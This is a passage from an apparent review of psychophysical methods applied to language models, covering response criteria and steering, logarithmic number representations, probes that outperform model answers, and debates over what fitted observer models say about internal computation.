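Sensitivity behaved like an ability, generally rising with size within a model family. Among 18 models, it also correlated at 0.67 to 0.70 with d′ on three of four other tests of when to act. The criterion could be estimated well for 21 of the 39 models that ran without reasoning, and 18 of those were conservative. Size did not determine the criterion, since two releases of Mistral-Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10. The criterion also had almost no correlation with c on When2Call, a test of when to call a software tool, or on one of the other tests. The criterion is therefore a stable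 property of a model on these questions, but not a general level of caution.

### A step instead of a curve

Unlike the logistic curve, the median Yes-rates of the 21 models don't appear to rise steadily as the evidence grows.

| ΔU | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-rate | 14% | 17% | 13% | 40% | 43% | 52% | 46% |

The Yes-rate jumps between −1 and 0 and is roughly flat on either side. Dong and colleagues used held-out questions to compare the logistic curve with a step function that has one Yes-rate for each side. The logistic curve predicted the answers reliably better than the step function for only three of the 21 models.

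This matters because the two models give τ different meanings. If the logistic were right, τ would be the amount of evidence a model requires before it acts. A step has no such amount. Suppose a subject answers Yes to 15% of the questions with negative scores and 47% of those with positive scores, whatever their size. Its d′ is 0.96 and its c is 0.56. Dong and colleagues found that τ is almost exactly a function of these two numbers:

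τ ≈ −0.09 + 3.22 c / d′

The midpoint between the average negative score and the average positive score is −0.09, and the distance between them is 3.22. The formula gives this subject a criterion of about 1.8 and a slope of about 0.5. The fitted curve predicts a Yes-rate of 40% at +1 and 65% at +3, but the subject answers Yes 47% of the time at both. The low Yes-rate on helpful actions raises the criterion, which makes the subject appear to need more evidence before answering Yes. In nine of the 21 models, the observed Yes-rate never reaches 50%, so the criterion τ is the score at which the fitted curve reaches a rate that the data never do. Dong and colleagues therefore use only the sign and rank of τ.

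The flat parts do not prove that the models ignore the size of the evidence, because each question describes the state only with words such as "slightly" or "very", and the model has to infer how strong the tool is. The position of the step is also ambiguous, because in every question with a score of 0 the tool works in the right direction but overshoots a little. Many people might approve of an ice bath for someone who is slightly hot, regardless of the rule.

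### A preference for the word "No"

A high criterion can mean that a model is reluctant to act or that it likes to answer No. Dong and colleagues separated these explanations by reversing the question. When they asked whether using the tool would be a mistake, No meant that the model should act. A preference for No makes a model look more conservative on the original question and less conservative on the reversed one. If b is that preference and τ_d is the threshold on the evidence, then

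τ(original) = τ_d + b and τ(reversed) = τ_d − b

Half the sum of the two fitted criteria gives τ_d, and half their difference gives b. Averaged over three reversed wordings, the results for two models were:

| Model | Original τ | τ_d | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | +3.07 | −0.17 | +3.24 |
| Gemma-2-27B | +2.50 | +2.80 | −0.30 |

Qwen3.5-27B's apparent caution was therefore almost entirely a preference for No, while Gemma-2-27B remained cautious when No meant acting. Two other Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B also mainly preferred No, and the remaining 12 of the 16 models tested stayed conservative. The reversed questions gave noisier fits, some of them unusable, so the exact split is uncertain for several models.

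JEV, a commercial model, returns a probability instead of text, so its responses can't be biased toward a particular answer word, yet it was conservative on FLIPACT too. The available options also affect bias. On When2Call, JEV was strongly biased toward calling a tool when it judged that option alone (c = −1.15), but showed almost no bias when it could also ask the user for more information (c = +0.02).

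### Moving the criterion

A fitted parameter is more credible if an intervention can change it without changing the others. Dong and colleagues first tried steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal states as it runs. They found the vector by training a simple classifier to predict the model's own Yes and No answers from those states, without using the correct answers. On When2Call, steering moved the criterion c toward acting in all five models in the main test. For Mistral-Small, c fell from +0.39 to −0.13 and the share of tool calls rose from 37% to 55%. The effect was weaker elsewhere, and only four of the 16 models tested passed all the checks, which included a comparison with random vectors of the same length.

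They chose the steering strength from those that kept d′ within 25% of its original value, so sensitivity stayed stable partly because of this selection. Distillation gave a stronger test. They steered a copy of a model and trained the unsteered original to reproduce the copy's answer probabilities on half of the FLIPACT questions. They then measured the trained model on the other half without steering. The table shows the values before and after training.

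| Model | Sensitivity a | Criterion τ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 → 0.55 | +2.33 → −2.11 | 60% → 64% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 → 0.73 | +1.88 → +0.86 | 65% → 70% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.36 → 0.35 | +2.17 → +0.30 | 59% → 61% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.59 → 0.42 | +3.47 → +0.19 | 59% → 62% |

No change in sensitivity was statistically significant, but this does not show that every change was negligible. Mistral-Small's slope fell by more than a quarter. An equivalence test showed that any change was small for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, but it was inconclusive for the other two models. Gemma's criterion shift also fell just short of significance.

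The effect is easier to see in pairs of questions about the same tool. Suppose a model's score for Yes minus its score for No is −1 for heating very cold food on a hotplate and −4 for heating very hot food. It answers No to both, but the correct answers are Yes for the cold food and No for the hot food. Adding 2.5 to each score gives +1.5 and −1.5, which makes both answers correct. Adding 5 instead gives +4 and +1, so the model answers Yes to both. The gap between the scores stays at 3. In Qwen3-8B, distillation raised both scores in all 354 held-out pairs, and the warranted action had the higher score in about 69% of pairs both before and after. Before distillation, the model answered No to both questions in 189 pairs. Afterwards, it answered both questions correctly in 50 of those pairs and answered Yes to both in 98.

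The shift carried over to six other benchmarks, where c moved toward acting in all 23 model-benchmark combinations that the researchers could score. The AUC, available for five of the benchmarks, never changed by more than 0.012. This is the best evidence that discrimination stayed the same, because the researchers had not used these benchmarks to choose the steering strength. The simple d′ can mislead when the two evidence distributions have unequal spreads, which is why the d′ of Qwen3-8B rose by 0.72 on one benchmark while its AUC fell slightly.

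Accuracy improved where a model had started conservative, and usually fell or stayed about the same where it had already been too ready to act. Training on the correct answers, by contrast, raised a by about 0.5 to 1.2 and accuracy by 17 to 24 percentage points, but it also brought τ close to zero. The gain in sensitivity did not carry over to other benchmarks.

These experiments support treating the criterion as more than a way to divide up errors. Something in the network raises or lowers the tendency to answer Yes for warranted and unwarranted actions alike, and researchers can change it almost independently of how well the model tells the two apart. The experiments do not show that the model compares evidence with a stored threshold. Much of the distilled shift on FLIPACT reversed when the question was reversed, so it was largely a preference for Yes. Raising the score of the word "Yes"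 in the teacher moved c at least as far on the other yes/no benchmarks, though less far on the two tests without a Yes answer. The steering vector also depended on the wording. In three Qwen models, the vector for "wise" was almost unrelated to the one for "unwise", with cosine similarities between −0.03 and 0.06, where 1 would mean the same direction. A single fitted criterion can therefore summarise several internal quantities that have the same effect on the answers.

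## Comparing behaviour with internal representations

Dong and colleagues could steer a model's criterion because its developer had published the weights. Access to the weights lets researchers record the internal states that lead to an answer and change them during a run. They can then check whether the network contains the quantity that an observer model assumes, and whether the answer depends on it.

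### Distances, probes and patching

A researcher records the model's internal state at one layer for each stimulus, then calculates the distance between every pair of states. If the states for 10 and 20 are as far apart as those for 100 and 200, that layer spaces numbers by their ratio.

A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in an internal state, with weights fitted to predict a property of the stimulus, such as its size. Accurate predictions for new stimuli show that the state contains information about that property in an easily accessible form, but not that the rest of the network uses it.

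Activation patching tests whether a model uses an internal representation to produce its answer. A researcher replaces or shifts an internal state during a run and checks whether the answer changes. The result applies only to the layer, token position and kind of change tested.

### Weber's law in Llama and Mistral

A logarithmic scale and noise that grows with the stimulus predict the same thresholds, so behaviour that follows Weber's law does not identify the internal scale. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (March 2026), Cacioli looked for that scale directly, mainly in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Cacioli later added Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and, for comparison, a version of Llama-3-8B without instruction tuning. The stimuli were 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, 19 durations from a second to a year and 14 distances from a metre to 1,000 km.

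Cacioli measured the distances between the models' internal states and tested whether they grew with the difference between two magnitudes, their logarithms or their powers. In a behavioural task, the models compared quantities in different formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", with ratios from 1.05 to 3. Cacioli also defined precision as the inverse of the distance between the states for neighbouring values, and checked whether it fell as magnitude increased. In a patching experiment, Cacioli used a probe to find the direction in which magnitude increased, shifted internal states along it, and compared the effect with that of shifts along 10 random directions.

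Cacioli registered seven hypotheses before collecting the data. The last column gives the verdict for the two main models together.

| Hypothesis | Llama | Mistral | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacing is logarithmic | Yes | Yes | Supported |
| Accuracy depends on the ratio | Yes | No | Not supported |
| Precision falls with magnitude | Numbers, durations | Durations | Not supported |
| Weber fractions differ between kinds of magnitude | – | – | Not testable |
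| Spacing shows a transition across layers | Numbers, distances | Numbers | Not supported |
| Comparisons show effects of both difference and ratio | In part | In part | Not supported |
| Patching shifts comparisons of digits | No | No | Not supported |

The logarithmic rule fitted better than the linear one at all 16 primary layers (the upper half of each network) for all three kinds of magnitude. In Llama's best layers for numbers, it explained 83% to 88% of the variation in distances, compared with 14% to 32% for the linear rule. For durations, the power rule fitted best at nine of Llama's layers and four of Mistral's. The fitted power for numbers was about 0.01 in Llama, Mistral and Qwen, which makes the power rule almost logarithmic, although such a uniform value may be the lower limit of the search. The study reports its weakest result inconsistently, with 0.68 as the lowest rank correlation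 in the abstract but as the lowest share of variance explained in the results section.

### From spacing to comparisons

Llama's accuracy depended on the ratio between the two quantities. Its estimated Weber fraction was 0.20, within the human range of 0.10 to 0.25, but the 95% interval ran from 0.04 to 0.36. Mistral's estimate was 0.53, with no published interval, and absolute differences predicted its accuracy better than ratios did. Qwen's estimate was 0.18, with an interval from 0.04 to 1.53.

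Llama's Weber fraction looks human, but its psychometric function is very different. Suppose an observer with a logarithmic scale and constant noise needs a 20% difference to be right 75% of the time. That observer should be right on about 57% of trials at a 5% difference, and should almost never make a mistake when one number is three times the other. Llama did much better than this at the 5% difference, with 75% correct, and worse at the threefold difference, with 89% correct. A subject that converts "three dozen" correctly on many trials and guesses on the rest would make errors of this kind without having a noisy sense of magnitude.

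The internal spacing was logarithmic in both Llama and Mistral, although the behavioural data alone might have suggested a logarithmic scale for Llama and a linear one for Mistral. Cacioli attributes the difference in behaviour to the readout, the step that turns information in the internal states into an answer. In support of this, Mistral scored 50% when asked which of two ordinary numbers was larger, because its choice depended on the position of the options. However, the planned patching test also used comparisons of digits, and both models got at least 97% of those right. Mistral can evidently compare digits with one prompt and fail with another, so the fault probably lies in how it handles a particular question format.

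The spacing does not reliably predict behaviour either. Both models had clear logarithmic spacing for durations and distances, but their accuracy on comparisons was between 47% and 50%. The version of Llama without instruction tuning also scored 50% on the number comparisons, although its spacing was as clear as the tuned version's.

The result for durations and distances may have a simpler explanation, which is that the stimuli mixed units. A model comparing a year with 200 days also had to convert units. Internal states for different durations in the same unit were more alike than states for equal durations in different units, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes. The registered plan required a switch to a single unit in this case, but Cacioli did not run that version, reasoning that both models were at chance anyway. That reasoning is weak, since the single-unit version would have shown whether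 conversion was why they were at chance. Grouping by unit may also have contributed to the logarithmic spacing. Durations in seconds are mostly shorter than durations in hours, so a network that only kept the units apart would already place very different durations far apart.

### Shifting the magnitude direction

The planned patching test failed because the models compared digits almost perfectly, which left little room for a shift to change their answers. Cacioli then repeated the test with the mixed-format questions. At layer 5 of Llama, a shift along the magnitude direction changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times the effect of a random direction. At layer 23, where the spacing was clearest, the effect was only 1.2 times that of a random direction. In Mistral, the ratio fell from 2.9 at layer 13 to 2.3 at layer 22.

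The study's text gives the change at layer 23 in Llama as 1.1 percentage points, but its results table gives 0.1. Layer 23 had about 40% of the early layer's effect if the text is right and about 4% if the table is right, so it is unclear how sharp the contrast between the two layers is.

The magnitude direction is also uncertain. Each internal state contains 4,096 numbers, but the probe was trained on only 26 magnitudes. A weighted sum with that many free weights can fit 26 points perfectly in infinitely many ways, and Cacioli's probe did fit perfectly at every layer. As a check, Cacioli found that the main axis of variation among the states correlated with the logarithm of magnitude at more than 0.80, which makes the probe's direction plausible but doesn't rule out others.

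Even with the right direction, patching a late layer might have little effect because the network has already moved the information elsewhere. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, replaced internal states while Mistral-7B added four-digit numbers. Changing the states of the number tokens strongly affected the sum before layer 14. After layer 20 it had almost no effect, but changing the state of the prompt's final token did affect the sum. If Cacioli shifted the states of the number tokens, we would expect a weak effect at layers 22 and 23 even if the model's comparisons rely on logarithmic spacing.

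### Logarithmic, linear or digit by digit

Cacioli presents the distance results as resolving a dispute about how language models encode numbers. Part of the dispute comes from the word "linear". Zhu and colleagues trained probes on LLaMA-2 and Mistral models and concluded that the encoding is linear, but their probes predicted the logarithm of each number. Their result means that a weighted sum of a model's activations can recover the logarithm, which is compatible with logarithmic spacing. The probes were also imprecise, with fewer than half of their predictions within 1% of the true number.

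AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, argued that language models represent numbers on a compressed, roughly logarithmic scale. They reduced the internal states for numbers near 10, 100, 1,000 and so on to positions on a single line, then calculated β, the factor by which the gap between neighbouring groups grows at each step. β is 10 on a linear scale, where each gap is ten times the previous one, and 1 on a logarithmic scale, where all the gaps are equal.

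The estimate of β depended on the method used to choose the line. With principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the states vary most, β was between 0.54 and 1.33 for the six models. With partial least squares, which finds a direction that varies with the numbers, it was between 1.15 and 14.87. Mistral-7B had a nearly logarithmic β of 1.05 with the first method and the highest value, 14.87, with the second, with a standard deviation of 8.28. The results of the two methods differ less for most models, because a β of 2, as in Llama-3.1-8B with partial least squares, still means strong compression.

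Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, found the same dependence on method in single units of 17 models. When they selected the units whose activity had the highest linear correlation with number, the activity of every selected unit rose or fell steadily as number increased. When they used a criterion that also allowed curves, they found that every model had units that responded most to a particular intermediate number. A linear criterion would have missed these units because their activity falls on both sides of the peak.

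The model's errors are the strongest evidence against a single magnitude scale. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, asked Llama 3 8B to compare pairs of numbers that differed in one digit. It was right on 94% of pairs when that digit was the units, 97% when it was the tens and 92% when it was the hundreds. An observer with a noisy magnitude scale should find pairs that differ in the hundreds by far the easiest. When the model added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, as though it had got one digit wrong.

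Levy and Geva then trained probes that place each digit on a circle, so that 9 is next to 0. For a digit t, the probe predicts the point

(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

Levy and Geva recovered the whole number in 91% of cases for Llama and 92% for Mistral by reading the digits separately, but in less than 1% by using a single circle for the whole number. They then moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 375 into 325, for example. The models produced the exact intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and a number close to it in about half. A comparable intervention on a linear magnitude direction produced the intended number less than 1% of the time. The digit representations therefore affect the answer, but the low success rate means the models may also use other representations, as Levy and Geva acknowledge.

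Cacioli tested this alternative by splitting up the variation in distances. Logarithmic magnitude accounted for 55% to 63% of it, and the number of digits for 8% to 15%. But Levy and Geva's account concerns the value of each digit, and the number of digits is a poor substitute for that. The stimuli were also unsuited to testing their account, because 16 of the 17 numbers from 10 upward ended in zero.

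Periodic patterns in a model's internal states are weaker evidence that it encodes digits than they appear to be. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers in every language model they examined, and even in the counts of how often each number occurs in the training text. They trained several small networks on the same text and tested whether a linear probe could identify a number's last digit from the network's internal states. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 100, the probe scored 85 for a transformer, the usual architecture for language models. It did no better than chance for an LSTM, an older type of network, although the LSTM had the stronger period-10 pattern. In the LSTM, numbers with the same last digit had similar states on average, but they varied so much around that average that the groups overlapped.

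The proposals are compatible, since an internal state with thousands of dimensions can contain both a magnitude scale and several circles. According to *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, Kantamneni and Tegmark found numbers arranged on a helix, a shape that advances steadily while it turns. When fitting an observer model, it is useful to ask which part of the state drives the answer in a given task. Llama's accuracy depended on the ratio when it compared "three dozen" with "twenty-eight", but hardly at all on the size of the difference when it compared 121 with 171. Neither task alone is therefore enough to determine how Llama encodes numbers.

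### Distances between years

Psychophysical similarity ratings offer another way to compare behaviour with internal states. In *The Other Mind* (AAAI 2026), Li, Yao and colleagues asked 12 language models to rate the similarity of years between 1525 and 2524 on a scale from 0 to 1. They describe the results as subjective time, by which they mean the apparent distance between dates, not the duration of an interval.

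They compared three explanations for the ratings: the difference between the logarithms of the two years, the number of digits one has to change to turn one year into the other, and a logarithmic distance measured from the present. If R is the reference year and both years lie on the same side of it, the last of these is

d = |log|R − i| − log|R − j||

When R is 2025, the distance between 1900 and 2000 is log(125/25), or 1.61, while the distance between 1600 and 1700 is log(425/325), or 0.27. Under the ordinary logarithmic rule, the two distances are nearly equal, at 0.05 and 0.06.

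The rule with a reference year explained the ratings best in most models, and this pattern was clearer in larger models. However, Li and colleagues fixed the reference at 2025 because fitting it freely gave results they couldn't interpret. When they looked for the period in which neighbouring years seemed least alike, they found 2024 for GPT-4o, 2020 for the largest Qwen2.5 model and 2010 for the largest Llama. These years are recent enough to support the general idea of a reference year, but not 2025 in particular.

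In the ten open-weight models, some units responded more to a year than to the same digits presented as a number. In the larger models, the average activity of these units was lowest near the present and rose with distance from it. In the best layer of Qwen2.5-72B, logarithmic distance from 2025 explained 76% of the variation for past years. Probes recovered ordinary numerical distance in early layers and distance from the reference year mainly in later ones.

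The agreement between ratings and internal states is encouraging, but Li and colleagues did not intervene on the states. Years in the distant past and future also clustered together in three embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers that reflect its meaning. The language models may have learned that people write about these years in similar ways, which would produce both the ratings and the internal pattern without any sense of distance from the present.

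### Information that does not reach the answer

A probe can answer a question much more accurately than the model it examines. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked seven models with 7 to 8 billion parameters questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. The models were right 50% to 70% of the time, although they compared numbers in the same notation perfectly. Probes trained on the models' internal states at the end of such questions were right 94% to 99% of the time.

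The comparison favours the probes because they trained on many labelled pairs, while the models saw one example. Fine-tuning on the task closed most of the gap, raising the models' average accuracy from 57% to 92%. The magnitude probes also depended on the number format. One that worked almost perfectly on decimals explained only 56% of the variation for numbers in scientific notation.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, November 2026) uses signal detection theory to examine such gaps in six open-weight base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. Post-training is the further training that turns a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into an assistant. The models judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI. The texts were 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 newspaper article segments and 238 textbook summaries.

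Laubrock measured how strongly each model preferred the answer "AI" to "human" and calculated how well this preference separated the two kinds of text. The table compares the probes' median sensitivity (d′) across models with the sensitivity of two model families' answers before and after post-training.

| Texts | Probes | Gemma 3 12B answers | Qwen3 8B answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.35 | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.68 → −0.80 |
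| Newspaper segments | 2.66 | −0.02 → +0.07 | −0.36 → −1.01 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | +1.64 → +0.68 | +0.55 → −0.02 |

A negative value means that the model preferred the answer "AI" more strongly for human texts than for AI texts, which a response bias cannot cause. Many models gave almost every text the same answer, so counting their answers would have shown a strong bias but not the reversed ordering of human and AI texts.

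The probe results do not show that the models recognise AI writing and then give the wrong answer. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached a d′ of 1.73 on the chat messages, better than the typical probe, so any network that retains the words of a text contains enough information for a probe to find. The internal states also showed no general sign of authorship. Probes that Laubrock trained on the newspaper segments separated the classes in the wrong direction when applied to the chat messages, with a median d′ of −0.46 in the Gemma models.

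The probes were trained on labelled texts, so they could learn which features marked AI writing in each collection, while the models had to rely on their own associations. Most of the post-trained models treated long words, nouns and hard-to-read text as signs of AI, but in the chat messages the AI texts were less formal than the human ones. Adding sixteen labelled examples to the prompt improved the answers in 8 of 11 tests on the chat messages, which suggests that wrong associations caused part of the failure.

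### What post-training changes

Post-training lowered the sensitivity of the authorship answers in 14 of 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average. The effect varied with the wording of the question, and sensitivity fell with all three of Laubrock's prompts in only eight of the comparisons.

To find where the change occurred, Laubrock exchanged internal states between versions of the same model. On the textbook summaries, the base version of Apertus had a sensitivity (d′) of 0.43, which fell to −0.04 after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example dialogues. Giving the base version the fine-tuned version's layer 16 states for the text left its d′ at 0.43, but giving it the states for the question and answer cue after the text lowered its d′ to −0.42. The reverse exchange raised the fine-tuned version's d′ from −0.04 to 0.41.

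By the middle of the network, the difference lay in the tokens that draw information from the text. The fall to −0.42 ended well below the fine-tuned version's own level, so mixing the two versions also has effects that neither shows alone. In lower layers of Apertus, the states at the text's tokens carried between 22% and 46% of the difference, while in another model, OLMo 2, they carried none.

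A training experiment shows how easily the readout can change. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts. Adding the labelled texts raised d′ from −0.06 to 2.18 on the newspaper segments and from −0.12 to 1.39 on the textbook summaries, but lowered it from 0.04 to −0.58 on the chat messages. The answers of the model trained with labelled texts to individual chat messages correlated at 0.68 with the scores of a news probe from the original base model. This model had apparently learned to answer from features that mark AI writing in news, and it still used them on chat messages, where they favoured the wrong answer.

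### Stated base rates

In the base-rate test, Laubrock stated in the prompts that an AI had written 20% or 80% of the texts, giving prior log-odds of −1.39 or +1.39. Raising this share from 20% to 80% should increase an ideal observer's preference for "AI" by 2.77 log-odds units for every text.

In the base models, it rose by only 0.18 to 1.40. In five of the six post-trained models, it rose by 3.67 to 10.93, which is up to four times too much. The sixth, OLMo 3 Think, remained at 1.21. An observer model fitted to these answers would give most base models a prior that is too weak and most post-trained models one that is too strong.

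Post-trained models may have shifted more partly because their preferences were more extreme in general. Measured in standard deviations of preference across texts of the same kind, the share stated in the prompt moved the base models by 0.9 to 3.3 and the post-trained models by 2.0 to 5.3. The shift also depended on wording, and in the post-trained Gemma 3 4B it fell from 10.65 to 5.61 when the prompt gave the share of human texts before the share of AI texts. An ideal observer would respond the same way to both orders, so the fitted strength of the prior partly reflects the prompt's wording.

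### Negated statements

Post-training had the opposite effect on statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Laubrock asked the models whether each statement in 748 such matched pairs was true or false. The highest possible d′ was 4.54.

| Model | Probe, base | Answers, base | Answers, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
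| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

The results for the Gemma base models are uncertain because these models gave the words "True" and "False" a combined probability of less than a third. But the improvement in Apertus and OLMo 2 is very large. Laubrock searched the fine-tuning data for these two models and found thousands of requests to judge statements as true or false, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. This fits the idea that post-training improves a judgement when the data contain valid examples of it, although a search of two data sets cannot establish the cause.

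The improvement arose in different places in the two models. In OLMo 2, replacing the base version's states for the statement at layer 12 with those of the fine-tuned version transferred 82% of the improvement, so the base version's upper layers could already use a better representation of the statement. In Apertus, the same replacement transferred at most 23% at any layer, and most of the improvement appeared in the tokens after the statement. The models' answers had improved by similar amounts, but the models had changed in different ways, which no analysis of the answers could have shown.

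The Apertus base model judged negated statements poorly, although a probe of its internal representations classified them perfectly. The model had the information needed to judge the statements, but this could not be inferred from its answers, and the probe's score did not predict how well it would answer. The probe may not even show that the network represents whether the statements are true. Every statement in the set contained a negation, so a statement was true exactly when the city and country did not belong together. A probe could therefore score perfectly by detecting whether they belonged together and reversing the result, even if the network had ignored the word "not".

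In Laubrock's data, a probe trained on plain statements and applied to negated ones had a d′ of −1.43 in the Apertus base model, as one would expect if it tracked whether the city and country matched. After fine-tuning, the same procedure gave +3.05, so the network now represented the truth of plain and negated statements in a similar way. Training a single probe on both kinds of statement would be a stricter test of the base models, because the match between city and country gives the right label for plain statements but must be reversed for negated ones.

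## When a fitted model supports a claim about internal computation

One observer model could describe the improved answers of both Apertus and OLMo 2 equally well, even though the improvement arose in different parts of the two networks. Whether that counts against the observer model depends on what the researcher thinks it describes.

### Three readings of a fit

Suppose a static Bayesian observer fits a language model's answers with a prior weight of 0.3. A researcher can interpret the fit in three ways.

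| Reading | What a prior weight of 0.3 means | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of behaviour | Average answers lie 30% of the way from the stimulus to a fixed point | New answers under the same conditions do not follow the line |
| Problem the system solves | The answers keep errors small, given the reliability of the readings and the spread of the stimuli | The weight stays the same when reliability or spread changes |
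| Steps it carries out | The network holds a reading and a prior and weights them by precision | The network has no such quantities, or altering them does not change the answers as predicted |

The last two rows correspond to Marr's computational and algorithmic levels. A summary makes no claim at either level.

Cacioli's *LLMs as Signal Detectors* is the most explicit about treating the fitted model as a summary of performance. It calls its mapping from psychophysics to language models "functional, not literal", and uses signal detection theory to measure performance without claiming that language models process evidence that way. Researchers already apply the same formulas to medical diagnosis and eyewitness identification. But Cacioli departs from this reading in concluding that instruction tuning mainly changes the model's response policy, which is a claim about what the model does and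 not only about its scores. The conclusion rests on Llama-3-8B at temperature 1, where sensitivity was 1.39 with tuning and 1.45 without it, while the criteria differed by 0.48. It is shaky because the AUC, the study's other measure of sensitivity, was 0.773 with tuning and 0.836 without, a gap about four times the largest change that the study treated as negligible in its temperature test.

Zhang and colleagues also treated their bandit fits as a summary of behaviour, describing them as a projection, whereas Li and colleagues inferred different cognitive processes from similar fits. Ma and colleagues make both kinds of claim. In their discussion of BayesBench, they write that "our analysis at this stage is behavioural" and that a mechanistic or causal account would need further work. Yet in the introduction they promise to infer the mechanisms of language models from behaviour, and they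 interpret Llama-4 Maverick's central tendency as evidence of computational principles shared with people. Their results support only the cautious statement. Some of the confusion arises because "strategy" can mean either a pattern of answers or the procedure that produces it.

Parameter names cause a similar problem. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) fits a model of the goals people pursue when they communicate, and acknowledges that a different set of goals might describe language models better. The fit will still divide a language model's behaviour among the goals in the fitted model, whether or not those goals describe it well.

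### The dispute in psychology

Psychologists had a similar debate in the 1970s about whether people store mental images as pictures or as sentence-like descriptions called propositions. Anderson (1978) argued in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* that behaviour alone could not settle the question. A proposed representation yields no predictions about behaviour until a theorist also specifies the processes that operate on it, and changing the processes can cancel the effect of changing the representation.

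Suppose a function f converts every state of one model into a state of another, and f⁻¹ converts it back. If the original model applies a step T, the other can imitate it with

T* = f ∘ T ∘ f⁻¹

Two observers can give the same response to every stimulus even though one stores values on a linear scale and the other on a logarithmic one. At each step, the logarithmic observer converts its state back to the linear scale, applies the linear observer's step and converts the result to a logarithm again. For example, the linear observer stores a marker at 0.8 and takes a weighted average with a prior mean of 0.5 to get 0.71. The logarithmic observer stores the logarithm of 0.8, which is −0.22. It recovers 0.8, does the same averaging, stores the logarithm of 0.71 and converts that back when it answers.

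Hayes-Roth (1978) replied in *Distinguishing theories of representation* that Anderson's theorem did not support this conclusion. One objection was to the assumption that an invertible function connects the two models. Such a function cannot exist if one model discards information that the other keeps. For example, a surprise question about the second marker's position would distinguish an observer that stores the whole list of markers from one that stores only a running average, because only the first could answer it. Anderson's argument is therefore most convincing for models that hold the same information in different forms. In people, the extra conversions might slow the response. A language model passes every token through the same layers, so its response time is little help, but researchers with access to the weights can look for the logarithm directly.

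In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), Matt Jones and Bradley Love criticised Bayesian models that explain behaviour from rational principles without considering psychological processes. They argued that these models had too few constraints, because theorists often assumed a prior without measuring the environment and rarely compared several Bayesian models of the same task. They still supported Bayesian modelling, but wanted it tied to representations and algorithms.

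Thomas Griffiths, Nick Chater, Dennis Norris and Alexandre Pouget defended Bayesian models of cognition in 2012, in reply to a critique by Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis. They argued that the critics had misdescribed the purpose of these models and had not compared the framework with specific alternatives. On their view, a Bayesian model mainly describes a problem and its ideal solution, and need not imply that the brain calculates with Bayes' rule. This answers the charge that such models get the mechanism wrong, but it also means a good fit provides no evidence about the mechanism.

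### The case for applying these models to language models

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, which Griffiths also co-wrote, argues for using the tools of cognitive science on language models. Ku and colleagues point out that researchers know the objective that a language model is trained to optimise, which they do not know for people. Because that objective is predicting text, they expect a model to do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even if the task has only one right answer. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an improbable series of words. Researchers can predict these errors from the training objective, but not from the cipher task alone.

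This argument gives weaker support to the Bayesian observer in magnitude estimation. That observer keeps the error of its estimates small, while training rewards probable text and, later, whatever else the developer chooses to reward. These goals coincide only where training also favours the accurate number.

Ku and colleagues also argue that a Bayesian model is useful even if a system only roughly approximates it, because the deviations show what remains to be explained. For instance, consistent probability judgements must satisfy

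P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

If probability judgements are consistent, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) equals zero. Judgements of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, in that order, give 0.1. GPT-4's judgements gave totals that deviated systematically from zero, in a way that resembled people's. Its answers therefore do not all follow from one consistent set of probabilities, but this does not show how it produces them.

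Behaviour sometimes also supports a claim about processing. Vision-language models easily find an object with a unique feature, but when only a combination of features identifies the object, they do worse as the number of distractors grows. They also attribute one object's features to another, at a rate that depends on how easily the features can be confused. Ku and colleagues infer that these models process several objects at once with representations that share features. This pattern of errors is better evidence than a good overall fit because the hypothesis predicts those particular errors, but other mechanisms that mix up features could produce them too.

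In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) are more cautious. They ask when a language model can serve as an explanation of human thought, and warn that "behavioral alignment can overstate explanatory equivalence". Two systems can solve the same problem with different representations and algorithms. A match also depends on the linking hypothesis, the assumption that connects a model's output to a human measure. For line lengths, a researcher could link human estimates to sampled answers, token probabilities or distances between internal states, and a match under one assumption may disappear under another. Shah and colleagues recommend comparing several models and altered versions of the same model, and treating a good match as a starting point for causal tests.

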